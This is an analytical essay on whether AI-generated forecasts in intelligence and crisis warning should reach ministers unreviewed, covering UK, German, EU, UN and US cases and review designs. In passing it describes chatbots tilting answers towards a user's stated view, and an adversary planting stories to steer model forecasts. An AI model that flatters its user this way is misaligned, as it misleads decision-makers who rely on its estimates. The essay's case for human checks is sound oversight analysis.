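The government's immediate response was modest. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings, according to the Cabinet Office.

*Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, which the UK government published in March 2025, says that analysts use words instead of percentages because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure could make them look too precise. The guidance does not mention AI. Its reasoning still applies to a language model that gives a percentage without being supplied with any evidence, but applies less well to a statistical model, which calculates its percentage from data.

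Under the same guidance, analysts should rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Rigour is hard to rate if no analyst has examined anything, and the published guidance doesn't cover whether a model's test results would count instead. The agencies may have separate internal guidance on AI.

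The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) says the formal route to ministers still runs through the Joint Intelligence Committee. In the year to March 2023, JIO issued 51 committee assessments, 32 intelligence briefs and 173 shorter products, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). That is about five products a week from a staff of roughly 100, few enough for people to review. America's satellite-image agency, by contrast, can argue that it has too many pictures for people to look at.

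JIO has also worked on a search system called INDEX, which is meant to use machine learning to help analysts find relevant material. The Cabinet Office's *Privacy notice for the Information and Data Exchange* (2023) says the service is for people who read national security reporting as well as those who produce it. A search system can affect which forecasts a reader finds, even though it makes none itself. If it ranks last month's report calling an event "unlikely" above yesterday's report calling it "likely", the reader may come away with the outdated judgment, even though both reports were properly reviewed.

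In January 2026 the UK government announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building open-source tools for public services. Some are meant to run offline or on secured networks to support national security and defence teams, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. The announcement did not mention forecasts.

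Machine-written text may be reaching ministers by a less formal route. In *The silent coup*, a New Statesman report based mostly on unnamed officials and advisers, Dunn (2026) says that language models summarise ministers' briefings and draft speeches. This doesn't show that ministers receive machine forecasts, but a summary can alter a forecast after it has been reviewed. An analyst might write that an attack is unlikely and that she has low confidence because her reporting is four weeks old. If the software leaves out her low confidence, the minister reads a version of the forecast that nobody at JIO approved.

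### British rules and their exemptions

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, examines the law that applies to this work. It concludes that the British government has been reluctant to regulate AI and exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules it does make, so the agencies use AI with few guardrails or consequences. Because the agencies disclose so little, the group had to piece together their uses of AI from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. Its account of those uses is therefore more tentative than its account of the law.

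The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains in its *Guide to Intelligence Services Processing* that the country's intelligence agencies come under Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018, not the UK GDPR, which applies to most other organisations. The European Union's AI Act similarly excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Ending these exemptions would do little to make the forecast of an attack by A on B more reliable. Data protection law protects people whose information an agency processes, and Privacy International is mainly concerned with surveillance, such as the use of AI to predict people's movements or pick out targets. A model that bases its forecasts on newspaper reports and brigade counts could comply with a strict privacy law and still be badly calibrated.

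Parliament could ask about calibration, but the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agencies, has lost much of its capacity to do so. The committee complained in its report that its staff allocation had fallen from about 15 posts to nine while JIO had more than doubled in size. Scoring a forecasting model takes statistical skill, and the committee says it could not bring in subject experts with the posts it had. The government has since promised it more staff and money.

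### Conflict-warning models

ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, releases forecasts that no analyst has checked one by one. Every month it estimates how many people will die in fighting in each country in each of the next 36 months. It also makes these estimates for squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. Africa and the Middle East contain roughly 13,000 such squares, so ViEWS produces nearly half a million figures a month, more than any research group could review individually.

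Anyone, including foreign ministries, aid agencies and journalists, can read the results online. The researchers test the models on past data and compare forecasts with later death counts. They have also run competitions in which other teams forecast the same outcomes. By the definitions used here, these forecasts are unvetted but tested. They are not finished intelligence, and a government that uses them can add its own review.

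Such forecasts can score well just by predicting that little will change. In a region of 50 countries, ten might be at war, and the next month one war might end and another begin. A forecaster who predicted no change would be right about 48 countries but would miss the new war, which is the one a foreign minister most needed to hear about. An agency should therefore score a model separately on countries that have been at peace.

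The German Foreign Office's PREVIEW system (short for prediction, visualisation and early warning) combines public data on conflict, politics and the economy into maps, trends and forecasts. The ministry has presented these as an aid to its regional experts, who interpret them before they reach senior readers and inform decisions on crisis prevention. If a quiet district turns red on the map, an expert can check whether fighting has broken out or a new data supplier has started counting incidents there.

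The European Union's Global Conflict Risk Index is a statistical model that estimates the risk of violent conflict in a country over the next few years. EU officials consider its estimates alongside expert judgment when they decide which countries to study more closely, and then write a fuller assessment of those countries.

When analysts use a model to choose which countries to study, a false alarm only wastes some staff time, but a missed case is more dangerous. If the model rates 20 countries as risky and experts examine only those, nobody will notice if it wrongly rated a 21st as safe. The experts need a way to add countries that the model rated as safe. Occasionally examining a few of those countries, chosen at random, would show how often the model misses something.

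### A flood forecast that releases money

Some humanitarian organisations have gone further and let a forecast trigger a payment. The United Nations' emergency fund, CERF, set up such a scheme for floods on the Jamuna, a large river in Bangladesh. The agencies agreed in advance how much money each would get, how they would use it, and which forecasts would release it.

The trigger had two stages. The agencies began preparing if a global flood model gave a more than 50% chance, about ten days ahead, of a flood of a size seen roughly once every five years. CERF released the money if Bangladesh's own flood forecasting centre then predicted that the river would pass its official danger level by 85 centimetres within five days. In July 2020 the forecasts crossed both thresholds, and CERF released $5.2 million.

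Severe flooding followed. The World Food Programme used part of the money to send about $53 each to more than 23,000 households around the time the water rose. In 2021, the economist Pople and colleagues found that these households were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got nothing. The result supports the payments, but the study was not a randomised trial. It also compared early money with no money, so it cannot show how much better early help is than the same help three weeks later.

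Human forecasters at the Bangladeshi centre may well have looked at the second forecast before issuing it. The scheme removed the usual meeting at which officials decide whether a particular emergency deserves money. People had made that decision months earlier, when they chose the river gauge, the thresholds, the sum and the recipients.

They also had to decide how many false alarms to accept. If a forecast is well calibrated and an agency pays out whenever it says 50%, half the payments will go to places where no flood arrives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the money achieves. Let b be the value of a dollar delivered before a flood and r its value if the flood never comes, both compared with a dollar kept in the fund. Paying out at a forecast probability p makes sense when

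pb + (1 − p)r > 1, or p > (1 − r) / (b − r)

If early help does twice as much good as money in the fund (b = 2) and is useless without a flood (r = 0), as sandbags nearly are, the threshold is 50%. Cash still helps a poor family that stays dry, so its r is higher. If r is 0.6, the threshold drops to 29%. These values are invented, but they show why more false alarms are acceptable when a scheme sends cash than when it buys sandbags. The two-stage trigger also limits waste, because the agencies spend little on preparation and can stop if the second forecast is lower.

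A mistake missed in an advance check will also recur until somebody corrects it. In 2016 a severe drought in Malawi left more than six million people needing food aid. The country was insured by African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that used a computer model to decide whether to pay. The model estimated that the drought had affected too few people for a payment. This estimate was based on the assumption that farmers grew a slow-maturing kind of maize, but many had switched to a faster-maturing kind that needed rain at a different time. The agency corrected the assumption and paid about $8 million, but only months after the harvest had failed. The model was estimating the effects of a drought that had already happened, not forecasting one, but a flood trigger could go wrong in the same way.

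A defence ministry could copy the idea for cheap, reversible steps. For example, it could agree that diplomats' families will leave B's capital if the forecast probability of an attack by A passes 30%. But unlike a river, A could manipulate the forecast if it learned the threshold. It could plant enough stories to keep the forecast at 25%, or push it to 35% every few months until B's allies grew tired of evacuating. Attacks are also much rarer than five-year floods, so the ministry would have far fewer past cases on which to base the threshold.

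### Leaders who ask a chatbot themselves

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI services for a second opinion, naming ChatGPT and LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. He said he asked what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. His spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, who researches responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

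Kristersson described using a chatbot for advice and brainstorming, and nothing he said showed that he had asked it for a forecast. But the same chatbot will answer a question about the chance of an attack. If he asked one, he would see the answer before any analyst did, and nobody at an agency would have tested the chatbot on that kind of question.

Tournament scores offer little reassurance to a prime minister who consults a chatbot, because he may get a single reply from a model without the scaffold that the best systems use. His wording also matters, because chatbots tend to lean towards a view that the user has already expressed. If he types "A is bluffing, isn't it?", he may get a lower probability that A will carry out its threat than if he asks neutrally. An analyst would at least know to ask both ways. Dunn describes language models as software built "not to calculate, but to convince",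 which goes too far given how well the best systems forecast.

A leader with good advisers may do no harm by asking a chatbot for a second opinion. He can take its argument to the next meeting and let someone with access to the secret reports rebut it. The danger is greater if he never mentions where his 10% estimate came from, because his staff then cannot check it and nobody will score it later.

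The cases differ most in when anyone checks the machine's work.

| Case | When the check happens | Who makes it | What a wrong forecast costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| British assessment that draws on AI | Before release | Analysts, then usually a committee | A mistaken policy, possibly a war |
| ViEWS | During development and after outcomes are known | Researchers | Depends on what readers do with it |
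| German and EU warning models | After the model runs, before senior officials act | Regional experts and officials | Wasted study, or no warning |
| Bangladesh flood trigger | Months before the flood season | Aid agencies and flood experts | Up to $5.2 million spent early, or late help |
| A leader's own chatbot | Possibly never | The leader or an adviser | Any decision the leader can make |

The flood scheme can act without a new decision partly because the most a false alarm can cost is known in advance. Nobody can set such a limit on a prime minister's conversation with a chatbot. His office could still give him a model it has tested on political questions, and have the software save each question and answer. Such records can become public anyway. In 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary,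 who had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on.

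## Arguments from speed, political pressure and responsibility

A prime minister who asks a chatbot about a war gets an answer in seconds, while an agency that reviews every forecast may need two days. Supporters of releasing forecasts without review can cite that delay even if review makes forecasts slightly more accurate. Both sides also argue about the number of questions, political pressure on analysts, and who is responsible for mistakes, and better accuracy scores would not settle any of these arguments.

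Much of this debate takes place in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence. According to a notice in the journal (2026), its articles express their authors' views and not necessarily official positions. They therefore show what some officers and scholars think, which may differ from what the CIA plans to do.

### Warning loses value while it waits

Sherman Kent, who helped shape American analysis during the Cold War, considered late analysis useless, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*. CIA director John Ratcliffe said of new technology, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time instead of one after another. In *Software-Defined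 Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier fears that American agencies could become obsolete before they notice if they don't change. These arguments support faster intelligence in general, and anyone who wants to skip human review would still have to show that review makes warnings late.

The chance that human review makes a response late depends on the period the forecast covers. Suppose the secretary of defence needs three days to evacuate American families from country B, and review takes 36 hours. If country A attacks within 90 days and every day is equally likely, review makes the evacuation late only when the attack comes between 72 and 108 hours after the forecast, which is one time in 60. If A attacks within a week, review makes the evacuation late about one time in five.

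A 90-day forecast can still be urgent. If it stood at 5% for a month and then jumped to 30% overnight, whatever caused the jump may be happening now. But a broken data feed or a misread article also produces sudden jumps, so the forecasts that seem most urgent are often the ones that most need checking.

The reader may also get forecasts elsewhere. *Sustaining Decision Advantage* notes that leaders can buy analysis from a growing number of commercial services, and that the agencies supply a shrinking share of what leaders read. If the secretary consults a vendor while the agency is still coordinating its text, the agency's review has not protected him from an unvetted forecast. This may be the best argument for speed, but it rests on a guess about his behaviour, which the agency could check by asking his staff where they get their numbers.

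An agency can answer most of the argument from speed by releasing urgent forecasts first and reviewing them afterwards. The secretary gets the 30% forecast at two in the morning, with a notice that it is provisional and a time by which an analyst will confirm or correct it. Until then he can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as putting transport crews on alert. The Turing Institute warned in its study that readers' estimates stay close to the first number they see, so if the forecast is corrected, the agency should replace the old figure wherever it appeared and explain what was wrong with it.

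The agency could also speed up the review. A June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief attributes the delay to cross-agency coordination, source validation and approval, which have not kept pace with the software. It describes a hypothetical ambassador who has half an hour before a meeting, questions an AI system, tests an assumption and receives a "validated assessment". The article therefore supports faster validation, not its removal. It calls for leaders to redesign the standards for sourcing, confidence and product integrity rather than abandon them. To show what AI can do at speed, it cites the 38-day air campaign against Iran, in which AI combined targeting data for strikes on roughly 13,000 targets. Targeting mostly concerns where things are now, so the campaign is weak evidence about forecasting.

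In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that this pressure rarely causes immediate errors. If he is right, an agency could drop human review, find no increase in mistakes over six months, and wrongly conclude that it had lost nothing.

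### More questions than analysts

In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, or about six billion a day, according to *Sustaining Decision Advantage*. An agency doesn't need a forecast for each one, but it might well want daily forecasts on five questions for each of 200 pairs of neighbouring states. No agency will have analysts review 1,000 forecasts every morning. If an agency insists on review, most of those pairs will get no forecast, and an unreviewed forecast from a tested model may be better than none.

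Analysts cannot review 1,000 forecasts, but the secretary cannot read that many either. He might read five, and analysts have time to review five. The number of questions is therefore a good reason to keep a searchable store of unreviewed forecasts, but not to send them to him.

A person or a program also has to choose which forecasts he reads. Suppose software picks the ones that changed most overnight, and of the 1,000, 20 jumped because of faulty data and ten because of real events. Two-thirds of the 30 forecasts it lists are then wrong, even though 98% of all the forecasts are sound. A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of its most surprising forecasts, which are the only ones he sees. The agency should therefore review whatever the software selects for him.

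People in the field disagree about whether officials should be allowed to search the store themselves. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports on workshops that the American think tank and an Australian partner held in Washington and Canberra. Technologists at the workshops saw direct access as a natural next step, since officials already search finished products. Intelligence practitioners worried about invented facts and wanted the generated answers to meet the same standards as an analyst's work. Participants also concluded that officials as well as analysts would need training, and that officials would probably be harder to train. That conclusion has held up better than the worry about invented facts, since the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

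### Pressure to soften a judgment

Reviewers have careers to protect. In 2025 two leaders of the National Intelligence Council lost their posts within days of the public release of a disputed assessment, and later reviewers almost certainly knew this. Managers under that kind of pressure can change a forecast without falsifying anything. If four people in turn each lower an unwelcome forecast by a tenth of its value, 30% becomes just under 20%, and each of them can defend the change as caution. A model has no career to protect, and releasing its forecast directly gives managers no chance to adjust the number.

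Analysts can also distort a judgment without outside pressure. SCSP describes how they become attached to their agency's existing position and interpret new evidence in its favour. It suggests that language models might weigh large amounts of material less selectively, though this is an expectation, not a test result.

But even if no manager touches a forecast before it reaches the secretary, whoever sets up the model can slant it in advance. An official who wants to avoid alarm could ask whether A will "declare war", which states seldom do any more, instead of whether its forces will kill 25 people inside B. He could add an instruction telling the model to treat official denials as reliable. He could also try four models and adopt the one that gives the lowest probabilities.

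A slanted instruction does more damage than a timid edit because it affects all 1,000 forecasts rather than one. It is also easier to prove, since an inspector can delete the instruction, run the model again and measure the difference, whereas a manager who shows displeasure with a draft leaves no record. Direct release therefore gives less protection from politics than it seems to, unless someone outside the official's chain of command can inspect the questions and instructions. Locking the list of questions before a crisis starts would also help.

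The existing safeguards depend on somebody seeing the pressure and complaining. SCSP points to ODNI's analytic ombuds in the United States and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security in Australia. If analysts no longer handle the forecasts, the engineers who maintain the instructions may be the only people who notice a suspicious change, and they would need the same right to report it.

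### A record nobody has edited

If managers edit a model's forecasts before anyone scores them, the score mixes the model's skill with theirs. Keeping an unedited series avoids this. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programs, argues for keeping such a series of human judgments. It proposes that analysts update their views continuously, as traders do, and preserve each judgment in its original form so that a Brier score can be applied to it. This lets an agency measure accuracy and trace a mistake to a particular assumption, though the paper does not claim that it will make analysts more accurate.

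But the agency can have that record without skipping review, because software can store the forecast before a reviewer opens it. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Daniel Suitor of the vendor Legion Intelligence says he wants each product to include a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. He also points out that when an analyst pastes only part of a report into an AI system, her reviewer doesn't know what she left out. The stored record should therefore include the model's inputs as well as its answer.

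Releasing a forecast can make the record worse. If the model gives a 70% chance of attack, the secretary sends ships and A backs down, the forecast scores 0.49, even though it may have been right about what would have happened without the ships. Forecasts that nobody acts on do not have this problem, so an agency that mainly wants undistorted scores has some reason to keep its forecasts to itself.

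### Who answers for the forecast

Martin, writing in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as work that policymakers delegate, and calls collecting and interpreting information "the responsibility of intelligence officers". If the agency hands the interpreting to a model, the delegated work passes to something policymakers cannot hold responsible. They can ask an officer what would change her mind and, if an attack she called unlikely happens, why she was wrong.

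He can put the same questions to a language model and get fluent answers, but the practitioners in The Cipher Brief warn that such answers are not a reliable record of why the model reached its conclusion. They think AI that replaces analysts' judgment risks producing work that sounds authoritative but "cannot be held to account". They object to this even though they want to replace the whole intelligence cycle.

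Still, analysts' accountability is less personal than it sounds. SCSP notes that an analytic product belongs to the agency, or sometimes to all the agencies, rather than to its author. After coordination and several layers of editing, nobody may be able to say whose judgment a sentence expresses. SCSP also suggests that agencies which cannot fully explain a model's output might treat the model as a source and judge it, like a human agent, by its track record and circumstances. Agencies already use reports from people whose minds they cannot inspect, but an analyst weighs those reports before they become finished intelligence. The comparison therefore supports testing models more than it supports leaving out the analyst.

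Responsibility can instead rest with the official who authorises the system. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, keeps commanders and agency heads accountable. To make that accountability specific, the official could sign a short authorisation that lets the model forecast border clashes up to 90 days ahead. The authorisation would end on 1 June, or earlier if the model's Brier score over the last 300 settled questions exceeded 0.12. Nobody should blame the official because an attack followed one 30% forecast, but others could fairly hold him responsible if he left the model running after its score had reached 0.15.

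The expiry date matters because conditions change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that existing methods of delegating work among AI agents and people rely on rules of thumb, adapt poorly to changing conditions and cannot reliably handle unexpected failures. A forecasting model approved in peacetime could run into the same trouble when a war begins, though the paper is not about intelligence agencies.

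The authorising official can answer for trusting the model, but can't answer for a particular forecast without an investigation. That is probably good enough for a forecast of next month's oil price. But a secretary who is about to mobilise troops because the model predicts an attack should want someone who has examined the evidence for that attack.

### Dissent and dependence on a few suppliers

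Analysts who disagree with a forecast can say so during coordination, but they lose that chance when the forecast goes straight from the model to the reader. A model may also reduce disagreement while analysts are still forming their views. In the June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal, a researcher at the National Intelligence University warned that generative AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretations, which works against standards that value dissenting views. She also argued that the software affects how analysts frame a problem, before they reach a conclusion. An analyst who asks a model for the likely reasons behind A's troop movements may never consider a reason it leaves out.

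Her remedy includes using several AI models alongside human judgment, which could let an agency report disagreement more openly than coordinated prose often does. Three models that give 25%, 30% and 35% have the same average as three that give 5%, 30% and 55%, but the secretary should treat the second set with much more caution. He can see the difference if the agency prints all three numbers.

Disagreement between models is useful only if there is a reason for it. A model instructed to argue against every forecast will object to the good ones too, and readers will soon ignore it. Separate models that reach different answers from the same evidence are more informative, but they still cannot replace an analyst who dissents because she knows that a ministry source has lied before.

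Several models may also share their mistakes, and if agencies buy from the same few companies, their forecasts will tend to be wrong about the same events. Suppose each of three agencies fails to predict one attack in five. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same attack less than 1% of the time. If all three follow the same model's answer, they all miss it 20% of the time. The secretary would see three agencies agree and feel more confident than he should.

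Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has said the agency will not let private companies dictate how it uses their technology, as The Decoder reported. His statement concerns suppliers' contract terms, but a supplier could still unintentionally change every agency's forecasts overnight by updating its model. Agencies can reduce this danger by keeping a fixed version of each model and testing updates before they switch. They can also buy from several companies, though different companies' models may still make the same mistakes. An agency would have to compare the models' mistakes on a few hundred questions with known outcomes to find out how much a second model adds.

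### How junior analysts learn

New analysts learn partly by doing tedious work. Practitioners at SCSP's workshops said that expertise comes from sorting through incoming reports, including ones that prove only loosely relevant, because analysts find unexpected connections in them. The participants called editing and review slow and inefficient, but also a core function that managers use to develop their staff's analytic and writing skills. The researcher in the CIA's journal similarly worried that writing with AI would reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts develop judgment.

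*Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (Turekian, Gabel and Martin, 2026) gives an example from outside intelligence. A student uses AI to assess a vaccination strategy and gets a clear, well-organised recommendation that would fail because it ignores unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public distrust. Someone who has watched such a programme go wrong would ask about the refrigerators. An intelligence agency needs people who will ask similar questions about A's army, and it cannot hire them all from outside.

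None of this measures how much skill analysts lose, and much of the loss could occur even if an analyst reviewed every forecast. An agency that uses AI to sort reports and write drafts has already removed most of the work that junior analysts learn from. If it also releases forecasts without review, after ten years it may have few staff who know how to resume reviewing them.

The agency can replace some of the lost practice. A junior analyst could forecast twenty questions a week before seeing the model's answers, and go through her worst misses with a senior colleague. That would give her far more feedback on accuracy than ordinary editing does. It would teach her less about when to doubt a source, so she should also spend time on raw reports with someone who knows which agents exaggerate. This training takes senior analysts' time, and an agency that adopted AI to save that time may be tempted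 to cut the training.

### Designs between full review and none

An agency does not have to apply one rule to every forecast. The simplest compromise is to decide by what a mistake would cost.

| Forecast | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price next month | No item review | Analysts check a sample |
| Protests in a foreign capital | No item review unless the forecast jumps | An analyst reads it within a day |
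| Attack by one state on another | An analyst reads it within a time limit | She adds her own forecast |

The stakes of a forecast are hard to judge because they depend on what the reader is about to do. An oil price forecast, for example, matters a great deal on the morning the president decides whether to release emergency reserves. The agency can judge the stakes only if policymakers' offices tell it which decisions are coming.

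Checking a sample suits forecasts that are cheap to get wrong. SCSP proposed that people spot-check randomly selected inputs to a model, and an agency could do the same with its forecasts. If a share f of forecasts is faulty, and a reviewer recognises every fault she sees, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of forecasts are faulty, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one faulty forecast, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. A reviewer who recognises only half the faults has a 78% chance of finding one in the larger sample. Sampling can therefore reveal that a model has developed a problem, but it does not help an official who has already acted on an unsampled bad forecast.

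For important questions, the agency could print the model's forecast beside the analyst's, with the main reason for any difference. The secretary might read that the model gives 30% and the analyst gives 15% because she thinks A's army is repeating last year's exercise. He would see that she disagrees with the model, and if managers had pressured her, the gap between the forecasts might reveal it. He might pick whichever number suits his policy, but her reason makes that a little harder, since he has to explain why he doubts that the army is repeating an exercise.

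An automatic hold stops a forecast when models disagree and sends it to an analyst. The agency should measure the disagreement in log-odds. Forecasts of 2% and 8% are six percentage points apart, but one is four times the other, and their log-odds differ by 1.45. Forecasts of 47% and 53% are also six points apart, but their log-odds differ by 0.24. If the limit were a log-odds difference of 1, the system would hold the first pair and release the second.

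Holds fail when every model is given the same planted story, because the models then agree and the agency releases the forecast. A could also exploit the holds by planting contradictory stories, which might make the models disagree and delay a true warning while A's brigades move. Each hold therefore needs a deadline, after which the agency releases all the models' numbers with a notice that it has not resolved the disagreement.

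Before any of this, the agency can let its analysts work with a model for a while and keep the results internal. Wayne McCool's advice at SCSP's summit to keep unrefined outputs away from policymakers fits that stage.

An agency can combine these rules. Suppose that at two in the morning its main model raises the chance of an attack from 12% to 30%, and two other models give 26% and 33%. The three agree closely enough to avoid a hold, but a forecast of war still goes to the duty analyst, who has an hour to check it. She finds that the main model counted one news agency's story five times, so she removes the copies and reruns the model, which now gives 24%. At three o'clock the secretary receives the 24%, with a note that one analyst has checked the evidence and that the analyst's own forecast will follow by noon. The agency also keeps the 30% and scores both numbers when the 90 days are over.
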